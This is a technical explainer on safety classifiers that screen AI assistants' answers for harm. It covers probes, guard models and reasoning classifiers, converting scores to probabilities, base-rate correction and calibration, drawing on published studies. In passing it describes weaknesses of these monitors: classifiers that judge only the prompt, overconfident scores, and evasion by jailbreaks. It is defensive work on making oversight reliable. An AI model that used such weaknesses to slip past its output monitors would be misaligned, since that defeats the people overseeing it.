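The new method is appealing because every token in the answer contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase should have less influence. When Lek and colleagues used the same trained model to predict the verdict directly, its average F1 was about 4 points lower. The new method's real advantage is probably smaller, because they had not retrained the model to give verdicts.

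LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 across six sets of prompts and answers, 84.9% against 84.8% for WildGuard, and the lowest expected calibration error. But its advantage comes from the prompts. On the three sets of answers, the published F1 figures average 89.3% for LLaDA-Guard and 90.4% for WildGuard, with average calibration errors of 7.0% and 6.9%. Its six passes therefore gain little for an output classifier. By hiding each word in turn, the method can also show which ones raised the score, and this may justify the extra computation when a person has to review a disputed refusal.

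### When the verdict comes without a usable probability

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict. The operator can still read the scores of the two label tokens after the reasoning, but it has usually made one label much more probable than the other. In one example from Chegini and colleagues, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

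Confident mistakes like this one make a strict threshold nearly useless. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to classify prompts and answers. With the threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms, the model caught 40.0% of harmful texts when it classified them immediately and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning generally improved accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would choose reasoning, even though it works worse when false alarms must be rare.

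The problem is worse when a service returns the verdict but not its token scores. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with prompted Gemini models, which gave a decision but no score to threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions. The researchers could not trade one error for the other by moving a threshold, and eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve the results.

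One substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared stated confidence with token scores for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The table gives recall at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Source of the score | Verdict at once | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label tokens | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence ranks texts in much the same order as token scores, but it takes only a few distinct values. If 3% of harmless answers receive a stated confidence of 95, and no answer receives a higher one, the operator must either accept a false alarm rate of at least 3% or flag nothing. On several datasets, recall at a 1% false alarm rate was zero.

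Another substitute is to run the classifier several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. This will probably help little. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) resampled the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter guard model and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Most votes would therefore be nearly unanimous, including many of the wrong ones.

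Averaging the token scores from before and after the reasoning is more promising. When Chegini and colleagues tested this on detecting unsupported medical answers, recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. They did not test the average on detecting harm. If a service hides its token scores, the operator can still train a smaller classifier on the service's verdicts and use that classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on probabilities from a larger classifier, but found that yes/no labels worked about as well.

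Reasoning may not be needed for most answers. Na compared the 3-billion-parameter guard model with a 2-billion-parameter model that has a classification head. Both were trained on the same examples, but the reasoning was left out for the smaller model. The smaller model had a slightly higher F1 on answers (77.3% against 76.6%) and was about 150 times faster. The two were built on different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning is still clearly useful when the policy changes from case to case. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, only step-by-step reasoning made the verdict follow the supplied rule.

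### Averaging the scores of two classifiers

Combining two imperfect classifiers can work better than using one if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested weighted averages, like the one in their two-stage system, on several pairs of classifiers.

Combining a probe with a small separate classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Two separate classifiers together did only modestly better than one. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, so the results are somewhat optimistic, but equal weights were close to the best for the probe and classifier.

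Averaging the scores of two models reduces random error more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors are the same size and have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the typical error by √((1 + ρ)/2). This reduces the error by about 3% when ρ is 0.9 and by about 13% when ρ is 0.5.

On jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the scores of the probe and the small classifier than between those of the two separate classifiers. They conclude that the probe and the small classifier make more independent errors than the two classifiers do. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because noisier scores would also lower it. The improvement from averaging is better evidence, because noise alone would not have produced it.

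The two scores need to be on similar scales before they are averaged. If one classifier's scores run from −20 to 20 and the other's from −2 to 2, an average with equal weights will let the first score determine the result in almost every case.

### Reading the answer alone or with its prompt

An exchange classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it can catch harm that isn't apparent from the answer alone. The vulnerability counts given earlier suggest that this helps against attackers, but they don't isolate the effect of reading the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier was also a larger model than the answer-only classifier it replaced, and it guarded a different version of Claude. The new system cost about 50% more to run but refused less production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073% for the old one.

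A classifier that sees the prompt may learn to judge the prompt and largely ignore the answer, because doing so can score well in training. Lek and colleagues tested for this by attaching each of 250 safe answers first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The share of answers flagged should have stayed the same, but it rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It rose by less than one point for NemoGuard, which has separate input templates for judging prompts and answers.

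Lenin and colleagues found the same fault in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, using 332 pairs of answers, each with a harmful and a safe answer to the same prompt. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. Random mistakes in judging the answers would have produced at least a few such cases, so the classifier was evidently relying on the prompt. The researchers then trained it further on pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same prompt.

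An answer-only classifier cannot make this mistake, and it avoids the computation needed to process a long prompt, but it misses any harm that depends on the question. Developers normally don't have this choice with a probe, because the activations at each token of the answer already depend on the prompt. An exchange classifier is better for most assistants, provided the developer trains and tests it on matched pairs.

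### Choosing under limits on time, cost and access

A company that runs its own language model and can read its activations should usually start with a probe. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer and can score the text as the model generates it. If the budget allows a second model, the company can send suspicious cases to a separate classifier and average the two scores. This arrangement suits high-volume services, but the company has to refit the probe for every new version of the language model.

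A company that buys access to a language model generally cannot read the model's activations. If the company has to stop answers midway and has enough labelled data, a classification head on a small model is the natural choice. If it has few labels, it can start with a released guard model that exposes its token scores, and test that model on the company's own traffic. If the policy is still changing, a larger model that reasons about each text is easier to adapt, but it is too slow to run at every token and its probabilities are poor at strict thresholds.

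Delay matters much less when the company reviews finished answers later, so it can use a reasoning model or run LLaDA-Guard's six passes. A probe loses most of its advantage in compute unless the company stored the activations, because the language model would otherwise have to process every answer again.

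## Turning a score into a probability with the sigmoid

All of these designs produce a score z, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of harm. Many other functions also map an unbounded number to the range from 0 to 1, but the sigmoid is the right choice when z is the log-odds of harm. Bayes' rule shows what those log-odds consist of.

### From Bayes' rule to the sigmoid

If an answer has probability p of being harmful, the odds of harm are p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

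odds of harm, given the text = [P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)] × [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often this text occurs among harmful answers than among harmless ones. The second, the prior odds, depends only on the base rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of harm = log-likelihood ratio + log prior odds

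If z is the log-odds, then p/(1 − p) = e^z. Solving for p gives the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts log-odds back to a probability.

If a text is 50 times as common among harmful answers as among harmless ones, and the base rate of harmful answers is 10%, the log-likelihood ratio is ln 50 = 3.91 and the log prior odds are ln(1/9) = −2.20. Their sum is z = 1.71, which the sigmoid converts to a harm probability of 0.85. Using odds directly gives the same result, since the posterior odds are 50/9 = 5.56 and 5.56/6.56 = 0.85.

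When harmful and harmless answers are equally common, the second term is zero and the score is the log-likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues derive LLaDA-Guard's harm probability for this case, which matches their training data, where half of the 40,000 examples were unsafe. They also point out that, with exact likelihoods, no other test catches more harmful texts at the same false alarm rate. But LLaDA-Guard only estimates lower bounds on the two log-likelihoods, and the difference between these bounds can be higher or lower than the true log-likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues also train this difference directly on the labels, which is probably a better reason to trust the probabilities than the derivation is.

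A linear probe or a classification head learns only the sum of the two terms, so the base rate of the training data becomes part of every score.

### Two verdicts, or several categories

Papers on guard models often describe the last step as a softmax. A softmax takes a number for each option, raises e to that power, and divides each result by the total. For two options, with a for "unsafe" and b for "safe", dividing top and bottom by e^a gives

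e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With two scores, a and b, the softmax probability for a is the sigmoid of a − b. For the earlier token scores, 4.1 and 1.9, this is 60.3/(60.3 + 6.7) = 0.90, the same as the sigmoid of 2.2. HaloGuard 2.0 uses a two-way softmax.

The softmax probability of "unsafe" no longer equals the sigmoid of the score difference when the softmax covers other options as well. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes a guard for prompts in Southeast Asian languages that applies a softmax to a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and takes the first token it writes as the verdict. Such a model might give "unsafe" a probability of 0.54 and "safe" 0.06, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other tokens, such as capitalised spellings of the labels. The raw figure of 0.54 is close to even odds, but dividing it by 0.60, the total for the two labels, gives 0.90, which is the sigmoid of the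 score difference. An operator who uses the raw figure as the harm probability will understate that probability by an amount that varies from text to text.

When harm categories can occur together, a classifier should apply a separate sigmoid to each category's score rather than a softmax, whose outputs must add up to 1. For example, an answer that insults an ethnic group and calls for an attack on it belongs under both hate and violent crime. If both categories score 4 and the others score far lower, a softmax gives each of the two about 0.5, while separate sigmoids give each 0.982. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *DuoGuard*, a small multilingual classifier, describes separate sigmoids for 12 categories, with a default threshold of 0.5 for each.

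DuoGuard's overall score is the highest of the 12 category probabilities, which can be lower than the probability that the text is harmful in at least one way. If three categories each have a probability of 0.4 and are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78, yet the overall score is 0.4 and the text passes. If the three always occur together, 0.4 is correct. An operator can't tell from the category probabilities alone which case is closer to the truth, so an operator who needs a single harm probability should train a separate output on the overall label.

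### What training with cross-entropy does to the score

Developers usually train the score with a loss called cross-entropy, or log loss. For an answer with label y, which is 1 if harmful and 0 if harmless, the loss is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For a harmful answer, the cross-entropy loss is 0.105 if the predicted harm probability is 0.9 and 2.303 if it is 0.1. A classifier that gives every answer a score of 0 has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 on each one. HaloGuard 2.0 starts training at this loss because Lenin and colleagues set the weights of its head to zero.

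Training changes the weights according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the score. The loss changes with p at a rate of (p − y)/[p(1 − p)], and p changes with z at a rate of p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dL/dz = p − y

The gradient is the probability minus the label, so training raises the score of a harmful answer nine times as strongly when p = 0.1 as when p = 0.9.

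This gradient is also why the output can be read as a probability. Say a classifier cannot distinguish between 100 training answers, and annotators marked 30 of them harmful. The classifier must give them all the same p, so their gradients add up to 100p − 30, which is zero only at p = 0.3.

The same property causes a problem in the middle of an answer. Cunningham and colleagues consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text, only one of which later turns harmful. If every token has the label of its whole exchange, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the harm probability towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Their loss for probes gives almost no weight to tokens with clearly negative scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. But because each token's weight depends on its score, the sigmoid of that score no longer estimates how often such text turns out to be harmful.

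A second problem arises when the classifier can separate the training data perfectly, with a positive score for every harmful answer and a negative score for every harmless one. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier then doubles every score and lowers the loss without changing any decision. For example, a harmful answer with a score of 1 has a loss of 0.313, and multiplying the weights by 5 reduces that loss to 0.007. Since p never reaches 0 or 1, the gradient never disappears. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that no finite weights minimize the loss in this situation, so the weights must grow without limit to drive it to zero.

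Perfect separation is common in large models. A probe on 46 layers with 4,096 activations each has about 188,000 weights, and a training set with fewer examples than weights is almost always separable. Human labelers disagree about some answers, so a classifier should be uncertain about them, but a perfect fit to the training set removes that uncertainty.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with noisy labels and more weights than examples. It proves that if training runs to convergence, the calibration error stays above a fixed positive amount and the expected loss on new data becomes infinite. If training stops at the right time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The right time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so in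 practice a developer would watch the loss on held-out answers. A penalty on large weights has a related effect. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs and a linear score, so it is more relevant to probes than to fine-tuned language models.

Lek and colleagues' results show how much extreme scores can raise log loss. Across seven test sets, Llama Guard 4 had an average log loss of 1.69, more than twice the 0.693 of a constant answer of 0.5. Its average squared error was 0.13, about half the constant answer's 0.25, so most of its probabilities were on the correct side of 0.5. Very confident mistakes can explain the contrast. When an answer with a large score is wrong, its log loss is roughly the size of that score, so if 8% of texts were wrong with a score of 20, they would add 1.6 to the average. LLaDA-Guard's log loss was 0.33.

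### Why large differences disappear near 1

| Score | Harm probability | Odds of harm | Change in probability per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 55 to 1 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 403 to 1 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.0003 |

The probability for a negative score is one minus the probability for the matching positive score, so −4 gives 0.018. Adding two points to any score multiplies the odds of harm by 7.4, but the probability changes less as scores get further from 0, which is called saturation. The probability rises by 0.381 between scores of 0 and 2, and by only 0.016 between 4 and 6.

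Rounding can then erase the difference. In a log file with two decimal places, every score above about 5.3 appears as 1.00. In bfloat16, a compact number format that developers often use to run language models, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1. An operator who needs a very strict threshold may want to place it in this range.

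Saturation also affects the search for a threshold. HaloGuard 2.0 flags an answer if one token reaches a harm probability of 0.975 or two consecutive tokens reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues found these values by trying probabilities in steps of 0.025. Near 0.5, each step changes the score by 0.1, but the step from 0.95 to 0.975 changes it by 0.72. The next step after 0.975 is 1, which no finite score reaches. The chosen threshold of 0.975, a score of 3.66, was therefore the highest usable one on the grid, and the search could not show whether a score of 4 or 5 would have worked better. Equal steps in score would have covered that range.

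Averages have the same problem. Say one classifier gives an answer a score of 4 and another gives it −2. The table compares this case with one where the first score is 8 instead.

| Scores | Average of the harm probabilities | Harm probability of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 0.551 | 0.731 |
| 8 and −2 | 0.559 | 0.953 |

The first classifier's evidence is much stronger in the second row, but the average probability barely changes. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores instead, both when they combine a probe with a separate classifier and when they smooth a probe's output over neighbouring tokens.

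Averaging scores works poorly when some of them are far too extreme. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average scores over 16 tokens so that one stray token cannot cause a whole text to be flagged. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 5, the average is −1.6 and the text passes. If the stray token scores 50, the average is 1.25, which gives a harm probability of 0.78. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 0.17. Capping extreme scores before averaging avoids most of the problem.

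The sigmoid of an average score is also not always a correct probability. For example, two classifiers might each give a score of 2 when the base rate is 50%. If their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule adds the scores, and the probability of harm is 0.982. If both scores reflect the same evidence, the probability is 0.881. Averaging gives 0.881 in both cases. The difference matters to an operator who reads the result as a probability, but not to one who uses test data to set a threshold on the averaged score.

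### Correcting for a different base rate

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data that is half harmful, and it gives an answer a score of 5, or a harm probability of 0.993. In use, only 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful. If everything else is the same, the log-likelihood ratio of the text has not changed, so only the log prior odds need replacing:

new score = old score − ln(old prior odds) + ln(new prior odds)

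The old prior odds are 1, and ln 1 = 0. The new prior odds are 1/999, so the correction subtracts ln 999 = 6.91 from the score. The new score is −1.91, which the sigmoid converts to a harm probability of 0.13.

The probability falls so far because harmless answers greatly outnumber harmful ones in live use. A score of 5 on balanced data means that answers with this score are e^5, or about 148, times as common among harmful answers as among harmless ones. Suppose 14.8% of harmful answers and 0.1% of harmless ones score about 5. If a million live answers include 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones, about 148 harmful and 999 harmless answers would have this score. The probability that an answer with this score is harmful is therefore 148/1,147, or about 0.13.

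| Base rate in use | Corrected score | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.993 |
| 10% | 2.80 | 0.943 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| 0.1% | −1.91 | 0.129 |
| 0.01% | −4.21 | 0.015 |

Statisticians have long used this correction. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) multiplies each class probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same calculation without logarithms. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the two-class version. For a logistic regression, the correction changes only the constant term. The statistics chapter *Rare Events* gives an example from research on wars, where researchers can save money by collecting data on every year of conflict but only a sample of peaceful years, and then correcting the estimates.

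Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the answers, so an operator who sets the threshold to produce a certain false alarm rate on live traffic doesn't need the correction. The correction is needed when the probability itself matters, for example when a reviewer sees it or when the operator calculates the threshold from how harmful each type of error is.

The developer also has to know the base rate of the training data. For the first HaloGuard 2.0 corpus, which was 30.2% harmful, the correction to a base rate of 0.1% would be −6.07 rather than −6.91, and a score of 5 would become a harm probability of 0.26. But the released model has no single training base rate, because it averages the weights of two models, the second of which was trained further on a corpus that was 50.2% harmful. It was also trained on token labels, and the share of harmful tokens differs from the share of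 harmful answers.

"Everything else is the same" is a strong assumption. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes a change in how common the classes are from other changes in the data, and the correction handles only the first. Saerens and colleagues note that the correction requires choosing training examples by label alone, not by content. Developers of output classifiers routinely break this rule by deliberately including many harmless answers close to the policy boundary, which are more likely to score 5 than ordinary chat is. If a score of 5 were only a fifth as common among harmless live answers as among harmless training answers, the odds in the example would be five times higher and the harm probability would be 0.43, not 0.13. Harmful live answers may also differ from the training data, especially if people write them to evade the classifier.

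Correcting for the base rate can also make errors in the score much more visible. Flores, Smith and colleagues warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) that adjusting for a known base rate works only if the original score is meaningful as a probability. If training on separable data has doubled every score, for example, the correct score for our answer is 2.5 instead of 5. On balanced data, the two scores give similar probabilities, 0.924 and 0.993. At a base rate of 0.1%, they give 0.012 and 0.129, more than a tenfold difference.

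When nobody knows the new base rate, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with a guess, use it to correct the classifier's probabilities on that data, take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing much. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on balanced artificial data and applied it to sets in which 10% of cases were positive. The average estimate was 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they reached with the true base rate.

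This error would be far more serious for rare harms. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the estimate is 1.1%, one percentage point too high, a score of 5 becomes a harm probability of 0.62 instead of 0.13. The method also depends on good initial probabilities. Both problems make it a risky way to measure harm in ordinary chat traffic.

### What the sigmoid leaves unchanged

The sigmoid converts the score into a harm probability without adding evidence about the text. It always rises with the score, so it keeps the answers in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged. A threshold on the score flags exactly the same answers as the equivalent threshold on the probability.

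Whether the sigmoid's output is a true probability depends on the traffic as well as the model. Lek and colleagues measured LLaDA-Guard's expected calibration error on two public sets of answers and found 1.9% on XSTest-Response and 14.2% on BeaverTails. Based on the base rates, one would expect the smaller error on BeaverTails. By Lenin and colleagues' count, 57.4% of its answers are harmful, which is close to the half in LLaDA-Guard's training data, compared with 17.5% for XSTest-Response. The texts or the labelling rules must therefore matter more here than the base rate, and subtracting a constant from every score cannot correct for either.

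## Checking and correcting the probabilities on labelled data

To check whether a harm probability of 0.9 is accurate, a developer has to collect answers that received about 0.9, have people label them, and count how many are harmful. If far fewer than 90% are, a simple formula fitted to labelled answers can often correct the probabilities without retraining the classifier.

### Measuring the gap

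A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every value q, a fraction q of the answers with harm probability q are harmful. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) uses this definition. Studies of guard models usually define calibration through confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its own verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, a harm probability of 0.9 gives the verdict "harmful" and 0.1 gives "harmless", both with a confidence of 0.9. Under perfect calibration, 90% of the verdicts with that confidence are correct.

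Exact scores seldom repeat, so developers group verdicts with similar confidence into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated, and points below it show overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

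Here is the calculation for 100 answers in two bins.

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.11, or 11%. Both points lie below the diagonal, so this classifier is overconfident.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and bins with few answers raise it. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 20 answers in a bin at confidence 0.8, the observed accuracy will typically be off by √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 0.09, by chance. The ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel between bins. Chance alone may therefore produce an ECE of a few percent on a few hundred answers.

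ECE can also be low for a classifier that has learned nothing. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its primary measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the harm probability and the label (1 or 0). Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, averaged over the test answers. The next table compares two invented classifiers on 100 harmful and 900 harmless answers.

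| Harm probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for every answer | 0% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.80 for each harmful answer, 0.05 for each harmless one | 6.5% | 0.006 | 0.068 |

The first classifier is useless but perfectly calibrated, while the second separates harmful from harmless answers perfectly but has a worse ECE because its probabilities are not close enough to 0 and 1. The Brier score and log loss both rate the second classifier as better, because they measure calibration together with how well a classifier separates the answers. A developer who only wants to know whether a correction worked can compare these scores from before and after the correction, using the same answers.

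### What a low average can hide

Suppose a classifier gives 50 answers a harm probability of 0.9 and another 50 a harm probability of 0.1. In the first group 40 answers are harmful, and in the second none are. All 100 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9 and 90 are correct, so the ECE is zero when the answers are binned by confidence. But the classifier overestimates the probability of harm by 10 percentage points in both groups. Binning by harm probability puts the two groups in separate bins and gives an ECE of 10%.

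Even with binning by harm probability, the ECE can be low when flags are rare and their probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 live answers have a harm probability of 0.01, which is exactly right. The other 100 have a harm probability of 0.9, but only 40 are harmful. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, even though the probability is badly wrong for every answer the system is likely to block. An operator should look at the bins around and above the threshold separately.

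*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows that a model's overall ECE can be much lower than its ECE on harmful or harmless items alone. The benchmark uses about 200 items from each of seven public safety datasets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Six general-purpose language models chose whether to flag each item, and Hu took their confidence from the probabilities of the two option tokens. OLMo-2-7B had an overall ECE of 12.7%, the lowest of the five models in the main ranking, but its ECE on harmful items was 31.0% because it confidently passed many of them. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, with an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones.

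Even perfect probabilities don't bring these class figures to zero. If 100 answers each have a harm probability of 0.6 and 60 of them are harmful, the calibration is perfect. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all 100, so its accuracy is 100% on the harmful answers and 0% on the harmless ones. Its confidence of 0.6 is 40 points too low for the first group and 60 points too high for the second. The class figures mostly show which mistakes a model makes confidently.

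Splitting the data by source is a cleaner check, and OLMo does just as badly on it. Its ECE was 44.6% on BeaverTails, the most relevant dataset for an output classifier because it is the only one in the benchmark made up entirely of prompts with their answers. Pooling the datasets let overconfidence on some offset underconfidence on others.

### Fitting a correction

The developer needs labelled answers that the classifier did not train on. The classifier's extreme scores are correct on training answers it has memorised, so a correction fitted to those answers would not change them. The developer fits the correction on one part of the held-out data and tests it on another, keeping all versions of a prompt in the same part. Hu split the items in half at random, fitted on one half, measured the ECE on the other, and repeated this 20 times to see how much the result depended on the split.

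| Method | Corrected harm probability | What it is fitted from |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid of z/T | labelled answers, one number |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid of az + b | labelled answers, two numbers |
| Isotonic regression | a rising staircase from score to probability | labelled answers, as many steps as the data support |
| Contextual calibration | sigmoid of z minus the score of a blank input | no labels |

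For temperature and Platt scaling, the developer chooses the numbers that give the lowest log loss on the fitting data, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes.

**Temperature scaling** divides every score by the same constant, T. A T above 1 moves all probabilities towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 moves them away from 0.5. Fitting a single constant takes little data. Hu fitted T on about 700 items, and it varied by about 7% or less between splits for five of the six models.

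Temperature scaling cannot shift the scores, though, so it fails when they are too high or too low throughout. If only 20% of the answers with a harm probability of 0.6 are harmful, no temperature can lower that probability to 0.2, because a positive score stays positive and so gives a probability above 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case outside moderation, in which Gemma3-1B stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 68.7% to 26.2%, and Platt scaling cut it to 3.0%.

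**Platt scaling** adds the missing offset b. Suppose that 73% of answers with a score of 4 are harmful, and 12% of those with a score of −2. The correct log-odds are 1 and −2. No single temperature fits both groups, because the first needs a temperature of 4 and the second needs 1, but the line 0.5z − 1 does. The base-rate correction in the previous section is the special case with a slope of 1 and an offset calculated from known base rates.

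The offset also depends on the base rate of harmful answers in the fitting data, so the developer still has to correct for this if the base rate in live traffic is different. Fitting on a random sample of live answers would avoid the correction, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a sample of a thousand contains about one harmful answer. A more practical method is to label a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of the rest, and to weight each labelled answer by the number of live answers it represents.

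The open guard model ShieldGemma probably needs an offset. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) fitted temperatures to several guard models and tested them on answers from BeaverTails. For the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, the fit reached its highest value, T = 5, but ECE fell only from 48.4% to 32.2%. Accuracy was 47.8%. But Lek and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 86.8% for the same model on BeaverTails, with an F1 of only 25.2% at a threshold of 0.5. A model that ranks answers fairly well but performs this badly at 0.5 has scores that are too low, and raising T would only move every probability closer to 0.5.

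**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. Suppose the fitting data are sorted from lowest to highest score and split into four equal groups, in which 10%, 30%, 20% and 80% of the answers are harmful. The third share is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 25%. The fitted probability then rises in steps from 10% to 25% to 80%.

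This flexibility helps when no straight line fits the distortion. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, isotonic regression gave the best calibration for four of five models, while temperature scaling failed on probabilities bunched at two peaks. But isotonic regression fits chance patterns when data are scarce, and it loses distinctions between scores when it merges them into steps. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3. An operator who needs a very strict threshold might find thousands of answers tied on the top step and be unable to flag only the worst of them. If all the answers used to fit that step were harmful, its probability would be exactly 1, and a single harmless answer that later fell on it would make the log loss infinite.

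**Contextual calibration** needs no labels. The developer scores a blank input, such as a single space, treats any difference from zero as bias, and subtracts it from every other score. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 gave a blank exchange a 0.992 probability of being safe, which is a harm score of −4.82. Subtracting that raises every score by 4.82, so a harm probability of 0.05 becomes 0.87.

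A blank answer really is safe, so a confident "safe" is correct and doesn't indicate bias. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Five of their nine guard models gave the blank exchange at least an 89% probability of being safe, and contextual calibration raised the average ECE on answers for all five, by 6.6 to 21.9 percentage points. The two models that clearly improved were less sure that the blank exchange was safe. Batch calibration, a related method, averages the predictions over a batch of unlabelled texts and subtracts the log-odds of that average from the log-odds of each prediction. On live traffic with an average harm probability of 1%, it would turn a harm probability of 0.01 into 0.5.

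A developer who is unsure which method to use can start with Platt scaling, because it includes temperature scaling as the case where the offset is zero. If the errors differ between harm categories or languages, a separate correction for each is worth trying, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that separate corrections need more data and can overfit.

### A corrected probability with an old threshold

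Temperature scaling doesn't change a classifier's decisions when the threshold is 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos prove this by noting that a harm probability is at least 0.5 exactly when the score is at least 0, and that dividing the score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Developers often describe temperature scaling as harmless because it can't change decisions, but the proof doesn't hold for other thresholds.

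With T = 3, an answer's score of 6 becomes 2, and its harm probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.881. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.9 used to block this answer and now lets it through. A score of −3 becomes −1, which raises the harm probability from 0.047 to 0.269, so a system that escalates everything above a low threshold such as 0.1 will escalate far more answers.

To keep the old decisions, the operator has to apply the same formula to the threshold. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.20. Dividing that by 3 gives 0.73, so the new threshold is 0.675. Platt scaling can change decisions even at a threshold of 0.5. In the earlier example the corrected score, 0.5z − 1, is zero at z = 2, so answers with original scores between 0 and 2 are no longer flagged.

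If the operator chose the threshold to produce a certain false alarm rate, it should be adjusted along with the scores to keep that rate. If the operator calculated it from the harm each kind of error does, it should stay where it is, since the correction is meant to change some decisions.

### How well calibrated released guard models are

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard models' calibration, covering nine models and twelve datasets. They normalised the probabilities of the two verdict tokens and computed ECE with 15 bins. On four sets of answers, the average ECE ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built on Llama 2 for the HarmBench benchmark. In their conference slides, they treat any ECE above 10% as poor, so all nine models are poorly calibrated by that standard. Many were overconfident, with most predictions above 90% confidence, but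 MD-Judge and the two Aegis models were not.

The results also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On answers to jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% when Qwen wrote them and 37.3% when Koala did. Each group contained only about 60 answers, so chance accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all 28 points. A company that replaces its language model should therefore check the calibration again, even if it keeps the same classifier.

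Jailbreaks damaged calibration much more on prompts than on answers. For the six guard models that classify prompts, ECE on a set of jailbreak prompts ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. On the answers to those prompts, it ranged from 12.1% to 30.8% across the nine models. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attack changes the prompt more than the answer, which is an argument for output classifiers.

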